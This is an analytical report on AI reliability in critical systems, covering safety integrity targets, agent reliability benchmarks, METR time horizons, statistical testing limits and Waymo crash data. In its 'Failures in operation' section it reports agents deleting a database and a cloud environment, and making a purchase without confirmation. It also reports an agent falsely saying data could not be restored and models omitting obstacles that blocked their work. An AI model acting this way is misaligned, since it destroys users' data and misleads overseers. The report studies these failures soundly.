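The model's actual rate, one in 1,000, is good enough only in the last row. The waterworks could also keep the model as it is and buy a better cutoff, a SIL 3 device that fails at most once in about 1,800 demands.

All this assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose one dangerous dose in ten comes from a faulty sensor reading that the model and the cutoff share. The cutoff would miss all of these, and people would receive dangerous water about once in 55 years, which is roughly 180 times too often. The figure in the operator's row is also doubtful. HSE's figure of one in ten is for someone who answers a distinct alarm with a clear written procedure, whereas under approved action a person would be reading 500 plausible doses a day.

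The model's error rate can also change which form of the SIL applies. At 0.18 demands a year, the cutoff is a low-demand device. If the model erred ten times as often, the cutoff would have to act almost twice a year and would be in high-demand mode, where the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour.

### Decisions about people

A benefits office can't look up its reliability target in a table like the SIL bands. In IEC 61508, as Ladkin quotes it, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so a wrongly refused loan doesn't count as harm. Emergency triage is an exception because a missed case can kill, and a hospital could set a tolerable frequency for such misses.

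Even with a wider definition of harm, somebody would have to decide what counts as an error. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Agencies can also err by refusing people who qualify or by paying people who don't. Choosing how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other is a political decision.

An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. If an agency decides 1% of claims wrongly, the rate could be 1% for everyone, or 0.5% for nine-tenths of claimants and 5.5% for the remaining tenth, perhaps people whose records are in another language. Agencies therefore need to measure the error rate for each group by independently checking a sample of decisions.

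Claimants also need reasons for decisions so that they can challenge mistakes. If the agency tells someone that her savings are over the limit, she can point out that it has counted her sister's account. The reason has to be the one that actually produced the decision, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its output. Decisions should also be consistent, so that two people in the same position get the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running the same task several times.

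Appeal is the closest thing to a protective layer, but it can be a weak one. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 200 of them appeal and 150 win, the other 850 errors stand. The layer has then failed on 85% of demands, compared with the 10% that HSE assumes for an operator with an alarm. Those who win may have waited months for the money. The agency might still take its 150 lost appeals as a sign that it makes few mistakes.

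### A fixed target, or better than people?

A critical AI system could be required to meet a fixed target, or only to do less harm than the people it replaces. Researchers in automated driving have long considered this question, and they call the second rule positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this rule as requiring a car to be safer than a human driver, usually measured by deaths. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a related rule, GAMAB (from its French initials), which compares a new system with existing ones.

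The best argument for the comparison is that rejecting a better system also does harm. Suppose the triage nurses in a region miss 200 serious cases a year and a model would miss 100. If a regulator insists on a model that misses only ten, the nurses stay in charge, and they miss 100 more cases than the available model would in each year of waiting. An absolute rule can also block a technology entirely. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that this can happen when lawmakers treat safety as the absence of any risk, because no car on the road could meet that standard.

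One reply is that the comparison may be impossible. A hospital that has never measured how often its nurses miss something can't know whether a model does better. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) adds that there is too little historical data on autonomous systems, and that they bring new kinds of risk. It's also unclear which people to compare with, since the average for all drivers includes drunk ones. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, avoids part of the problem by using a model of a competent and careful driver, which in effect turns the comparison into a fixed test.

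A more serious objection is that one model's errors repeat at every site that uses it. The nurses' 200 misses are scattered, because nurses differ in what they know and a colleague may notice what one of them overlooked. The model's 100 misses could all be patients on a drug that suppresses fever, at every hospital in the region. Total harm would have halved, but those patients would be worse off than before. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists such transfers of risk, along with negligence and equity, among the reasons a lower total is not enough.

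Repeated mistakes matter even more where failures combine. If ten grid control centres use the same model and all make the same mistake on one cold evening, they could cause a blackout. Each grid could probably cope with unrelated mistakes on different days, even though each centre's failure rate would be the same.

Supporters of the comparison can answer that a shared error is easier to fix, since one update corrects it everywhere, while hospitals have to retrain nurses one at a time. This helps only once somebody has noticed the pattern, and only if the update doesn't introduce another error everywhere. Conventional software repeats its errors too, and industries manage that by backing it up with equipment of a different design. So repetition seems a good reason to set a separate limit on shared failures, but not to give up the comparison with people.

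The strongest argument for a fixed target comes from how the risk across protective layers is calculated. The petrol tank's shut-off is allowed to fail at most once in 200 demands. A model that failed once in 20 would fail half as often as a typical operator, but explosions would be ten times as frequent as the site had decided to tolerate. The other layers can't make up the difference because the calculation already includes them.

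But fixed targets often began as comparisons themselves. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target goes back to the accident rate of the 1960s, and IEC 61508 defines safety by society's current values. Ladkin points out that Germans went on driving when more than 5,000 people a year were dying on their roads, so by the standard's definition the roads were safe. Comparing a system with people has the same weakness, because matching today's performance can become an excuse for not doing much better.

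The sensible rule depends mainly on what the model replaces. If it replaces a shut-off or a relay, the fixed target should stay, because the rest of the plant's protection depends on that target. In triage or benefit claims, people now make the judgement and nobody has set a target, so a reasonable minimum is that the model does better than those people. It should meet that minimum for each affected group as well as overall, and there should be a separate check for errors that every site would share.

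## How reliable are today's generative models?

The best generative models can now finish some programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. They also fail on a sizeable share of the tasks researchers set them, and can succeed at a task in one run but fail at it in the next. Most public measurements come from customer service, web research and programming, so they are only indirect evidence of how reliable the models would be in control rooms and benefits offices.

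### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed of these tests. They scored 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1. The metrics fall under four dimensions that the group drew from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
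|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to be wrong? | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
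| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the violations |

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys.

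The agents did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats or injected faults into the tools. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the metric is designed not to measure accuracy.

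Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. The first succeeds four times out of five on every task, so it scores 0.36. The second always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. An operator could test the second agent to find the tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Testing wouldn't identify such tasks for the first agent, because it may fail any task on any run.

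The formula in the group's preprint mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, which made the models look less consistent than they were. The group has since corrected it.

### What the models scored

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose only a little. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The table's figures come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks.

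| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Coping with tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coping with reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
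| Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With five runs per task, even the best outcome consistency score, 0.87, means the agent had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks. For the lowest score, 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which would make it harder for an investigator to reconstruct why a procedure went wrong.

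On robustness, nearly all the agents handled tool timeouts and errors well, but reworded instructions caused more trouble. The score for rewording is the ratio of accuracy after rewording to accuracy before it. The most reliable agent scored 0.84. At that score, an agent that solved 75% of tasks in their original wording would solve 63% after rewording.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration has improved in recent models, but the most accurate agent in the study scored only 0.54 on discrimination. If a control room let such an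 agent handle the cases it was sure of and sent the rest to an engineer, it would be sorting them almost at random.

Safety improved more clearly. The most accurate agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks, compared with 33% for the worst. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. However, another language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

The contrast between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how one reads the scale. A weak agent earns reliability points for failing consistently, and most agents were already near the maximum for tool faults, so the overall reliability score had limited room to rise. From the least accurate agent to the most reliable one, the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Reliability still improves less, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The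 low scores for discrimination don't depend on this averaging, and they seem more worrying for anyone who wants to give an agent authority.

The benchmarks are also narrow. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points, and each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some agents had been able to look up GAIA's answers, but the group fixed this for the final version.

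As of late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three were more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a model's consistency on one kind of task is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

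Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were released too late for the study. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both, along with four other models, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The test measured quality rather than repeatability, but the results make it unlikely that the newest models no longer have the problem.

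### Why a long time horizon is not enough

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

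To calculate a horizon, METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. The human testers are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours.

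A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all 27-hour tasks, which may be fine for a programmer who can discard a bad attempt and run another. Designers of a critical system need to know how short a task must be before the model almost never fails, and that length can be much shorter than the 27-hour horizon. METR also publishes horizons at 80% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, quotes METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

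METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough figure follows from METR's type of curve, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then reaches 99% at tasks of about 30 seconds and 99.9% at tasks of about two seconds. These extrapolations go far beyond the data and shouldn't pass for measurements, but they show how little a 50% horizon settles. Even 99% success would be too low for many of the jobs in the waterworks example of the previous section.

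Horizons at higher success rates may be growing just as fast. METR expects this because the 50% and 80% trends look alike. If the 99% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 30 seconds to an hour in about two years. Anyone who argues from GPT-5's figures that models will never be reliable enough has to explain why that growth would stop.

METR's time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that errors in the human task times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier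 than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Performance also drops outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on agents doing tasks for the company's own researchers. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

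*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such internal data to estimate horizons at 80% success. Its ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 26.7 hours extrapolated from benchmarks. The comparison is rough, and Naam notes that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate without showing any fault in the agent. Impossible tasks probably explain some of the gap, but there would have to be a great many of them to explain a factor of more than 100.

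### How errors add up over many steps

An agent often has to get a whole chain of steps right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps without an error (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50). To finish 69 steps correctly 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 6,900 steps.

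METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives this some support, noting that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But GPT-5's results contradict the formula. With a constant error rate per minute of work, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed short tasks more often than the formula predicts.

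One reason is that errors cluster. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 69 steps each with 99% accuracy per step, so it makes 69 errors. If every error falls in a different task, 69 tasks fail, but only seven fail if the agent misunderstands those seven from the start and makes about ten errors in each.

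Agents can also correct their own errors. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 69 steps rises from 50% to 93%. This works well in programming, where a failed test exposes the mistake and the agent can edit the code. It works less well when nothing exposes the error or the step can't be undone.

Dependence between steps can also make failure more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that models made more mistakes when their input already contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect. So pⁿ is useful for showing that 99% reliability per step can be too low for a long procedure, but an operator who wants to know the failure rate of a 69-step procedure has to test the whole procedure.

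### Where the errors come from

**Fabrication.** *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

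Later training should correct this, but the usual way of grading rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores produce models that guess. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the user requires. At t = 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, and the same guess would lose six points on average.

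OpenAI's figures, published alongside the paper, show that the usual scoring by accuracy hides how often models answer wrongly. On a test of obscure facts, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but an engineer asking for a relay setting would be much better off with the newer one. A plant's settings and tag numbers are like birthdays in that nobody can infer them from general knowledge. Searching the plant's documents, as Genie and Neutron do, can supply them.

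At temperature zero, the same input should in principle always produce the same text, but in a busy data centre it often doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change as well.

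In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The group then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. An operator could therefore require repeatable output, which would help an investigator reproduce a fault.

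**Wording.** Repeatability applies only to identical input, and people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. "Take the line out of service" and "remove the line from service" are different inputs to a model, and nothing guarantees that they will produce the same result. The Princeton results suggest that training has reduced this sensitivity to wording but not eliminated it. It would matter for uses such as CAISO's outage requests, where many people write the free-text notes.

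An agent can be wrong without detecting it. It usually reports its confidence by generating text, through the same learned calculation that produced the answer. If the model has misread a diagram, its estimate of its own accuracy rests on the same misreading. Grading that rewards guesses adds to the problem, because during training a hesitant answer scored no higher than a confident one.

Models may also fail to report problems. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such omissions matter for approved action because an engineer may have to approve an outage study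 that looks complete even though the agent couldn't open the file of line ratings, finished without it and didn't mention the problem.

### Failures in operation

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Rabanser and colleagues mention this case along with two others. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the user's required confirmation. New York City's official chatbot gave business owners advice that was illegal to follow.

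The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service that other companies rely on had been down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error and said the engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

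Amazon's explanation may well be correct, but it doesn't settle much. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but few engineers would have chosen to fix a problem that way. The outage required both the permission and the choice. The Replit case is similar, since only an instruction not to touch the database protected it, and a language model can fail to follow an instruction.

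These incidents show which failures are possible but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. They also come from software and customer service, where companies have given agents the authority to act. The advisory tools in power grids and nuclear plants have had less opportunity to cause such incidents, so the lack of prominent cases there is weak evidence about the models' reliability.

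### Better than physicians, on cases with known answers

Some recent evidence is much more favourable. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%, according to *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system was also more accurate on more typical emergency cases, where knowing many rare facts might be less of an advantage, by 80% to 47%.

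This is a strong result by the comparative standard, which only requires a system to do better than the people it replaces. On the emergency cases, the system made fewer than half as many errors as the physicians. It was still wrong in one case out of five, which would be far too often if it started treatment on its own. Its advice could help a great deal if physicians can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, but accuracy figures alone don't show whether they can, or whether the system keeps making errors on the same kinds of patient. Simulated patients also give clear answers, unlike many people in an emergency department.

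Each of those cases also had a known diagnosis to check the answer against. Developers have quickly improved models at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and software rewards the attempts that succeed. This method needs an easy and dependable way to recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three metrics, mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that models may not have improved as much at work that is harder to check.

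In METR's newest tests, staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at open-ended work. The best recent ones reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

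*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so the two publications aren't independent, but the results from Epoch AI and METR support both.

If they are right, progress will be uneven across critical systems. Power-flow software can test whether a switching plan overloads a line, so developers can train a model on millions of plans and score every attempt. The correct decision on a disputed benefit claim may depend on how a tribunal would read an ambiguous rule, and few claims reach a tribunal. A patient's outcome is known only weeks later and depends on the treatment as much as on the triage decision. Better scores in mathematics are therefore a much stronger reason to expect better switching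 plans than to expect better decisions about claimants or patients.

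## Can testing show that a model is reliable enough?

Testing can show that a model fails less than about once in 10,000 decisions, if someone can check tens of thousands of realistic cases. It can't show that a model meets the failure rates aviation requires, because the test would take hundreds of thousands of years. Between these extremes, the failure rate that testing can establish depends on how many decisions the system makes, how quickly errors are discovered and how often the vendor changes the model.

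### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who see such a clean run can rule out any value of p that would have made it very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the highest failure rate they can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

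p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three. The table applies it to the targets discussed earlier, including those of the waterworks whose model sets the chlorine dose 500 times a day.

| Claim to support | Clean run needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error in 180 decisions (waterworks with an alarm and a cutoff) | 540 decisions | 1 day |
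| 1 in 1,800 (waterworks with a cutoff only) | 5,400 decisions | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 6 weeks at CAISO's 700 outage requests a day |
| 1 in 1.8 million (waterworks with no other protection) | 5.4 million decisions | 30 years |
| 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1, continuous) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (aviation) | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

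A good cutoff therefore makes the waterworks safer and shortens the test of the model from 30 years to 11 days.

A model has to be much better than its target to be likely to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000. Engineers can design the test to allow some failures, but it then needs about 47,000 trials to allow one failure and 63,000 to allow two.

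### What two papers concluded in 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to see a failure in a flight system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

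The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In an older experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept targets looser than one failure in ten million hours or give up measuring reliability by experiment.

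Butler and Finelli found one exception, which matters for language models. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can't run much faster than the flight. But if a system gets one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to decide whether each answer is right.

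Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

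After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is therefore only 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the system would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without one.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They accepted that designers might build a program that meets an extreme reliability target, but the designers wouldn't know they had done so until the program had been in use for a very long time.

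Britain's nuclear industry had already adapted to this. Under its guidelines, no one could ever claim a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a universal limit of about that size. In their 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set one and wrote that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

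### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three holds only if the test cases come from the operational profile, the testers notice every failure, the trials are independent and the system stays the same, and all four conditions are hard to meet with generative models.

An operational profile is already hard to write for a pressure trip, which has a few sensor readings as inputs. A language model accepts any text, so its profile includes every way of phrasing a request, along with typing errors and odd attachments. Benchmarks don't supply such a profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks are meant to rank models on fixed sets of tasks, regardless of the mix of tasks a particular user has. The profile also changes as staff learn what the tool can do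 and give it harder work.

Suppose 99% of a grid operator's requests are routine, and the model fails on one in 100,000 of those. The other 1% are difficult requests that come during storms, and the model fails on one in 100 of them. Overall, it fails about once in 9,000 requests. In a week of storms, when half the requests are difficult, it fails about once in 200.

Unnoticed failures weaken the evidence. If testers catch only a share d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(d × n). In the benefits agency described earlier, 150 of 1,000 wrongly refused claimants won an appeal, so d was 0.15. If that agency relied on appeals to find errors and saw no successful appeals in 30,000 decisions, it could claim only that fewer than one in 1,500 decisions was a wrongful refusal.

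Test cases are not independent when many of them are nearly the same. If a vendor generates 30,000 test requests by changing the names and dates in 300 templates, a model that handles one version of a template will probably handle the other 99. The evidence is then closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the limit on the failure rate is closer to one in 100.

The steps of an agent's procedure aren't independent, so 100 completed procedures of 300 steps each count as 100 trials, not 30,000.

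### What a new version or prompt does to the evidence

Littlewood and Strigini explained why even repairing a program can invalidate earlier evidence of its reliability. A bad fix can make the program much worse, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the program for a long time without a failure. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of the program. Retraining a language model can change weights throughout the network, so nobody can identify a kind of request that the update did not affect.

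A new prompt changes the input on every trial, even though the weights stay the same. The Princeton tests showed that rewording alone can lower an agent's accuracy, so an operator can't assume that a clearer prompt is safer. New documents in a search tool's database can also change the answers.

An unchanged model can also become less accurate when the plant changes. CISA warns of this model drift, which occurs when the input data differ from the training data, for instance after a change in the production process.

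Strictly speaking, the count of error-free trials restarts at zero after each change to the model. If the waterworks' provider replaces its model every four months, each version makes about 60,000 decisions. A perfect record over all of them would support a claim of at most one error in 20,000 decisions, but that record would be complete only when the version was replaced.

The provider's record with earlier versions gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten versions in a row met the waterworks' target, the eleventh would still have a one-in-twelve chance of missing it.

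Operators can reuse some of the old evidence by replaying past requests through the new version. Suppose tests have put the old version's error rate below one in 10,000, and the two versions give the same answer on 30,000 recorded requests. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so its error rate is below about one in 5,000, with slightly less than 95% confidence. Nobody has to check the 30,000 answers again. This works for outputs that a program can compare, such as "approved" or "denied". It works less well for a page of advice, and it doesn't work for an agent whose actions would have changed what happened next.

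The other option is to freeze the model, prompt and tools. The evidence then keeps accumulating, but the operator misses improvements, including fixes for known errors.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best test so far of whether a fleet can gather enough evidence of reliability. Many cars with the same software do the same job, and a serious crash is hard to overlook. The statistical problem is the same as for a chatbot, though the software is different.

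In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing with the usual statistical confidence that the fleet had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take only 161 million miles.

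The robotaxi company Waymo has since passed the last of these distances. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million through March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles in three months, a distance that would have taken RAND's hypothetical fleet more than two years.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. The approximate counts in this table follow from its published percentages and differences.

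| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Three serious crashes would be consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine over the same distance, and even nine would be a reduction of about 85%. The fleet needed far fewer than 11 billion miles to show this because the improvement is much greater than 20% and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

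The evidence on deaths alone is still thin. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers, slightly more than Waymo has driven.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

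These comparisons have limits. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company leaves freeways out of its human benchmark. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that never reach police records, though that share may differ between cities.

Empty cars could also distort the results, but they probably explain little of the gap. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. But crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those injuries don't depend on whether anyone is in the car.

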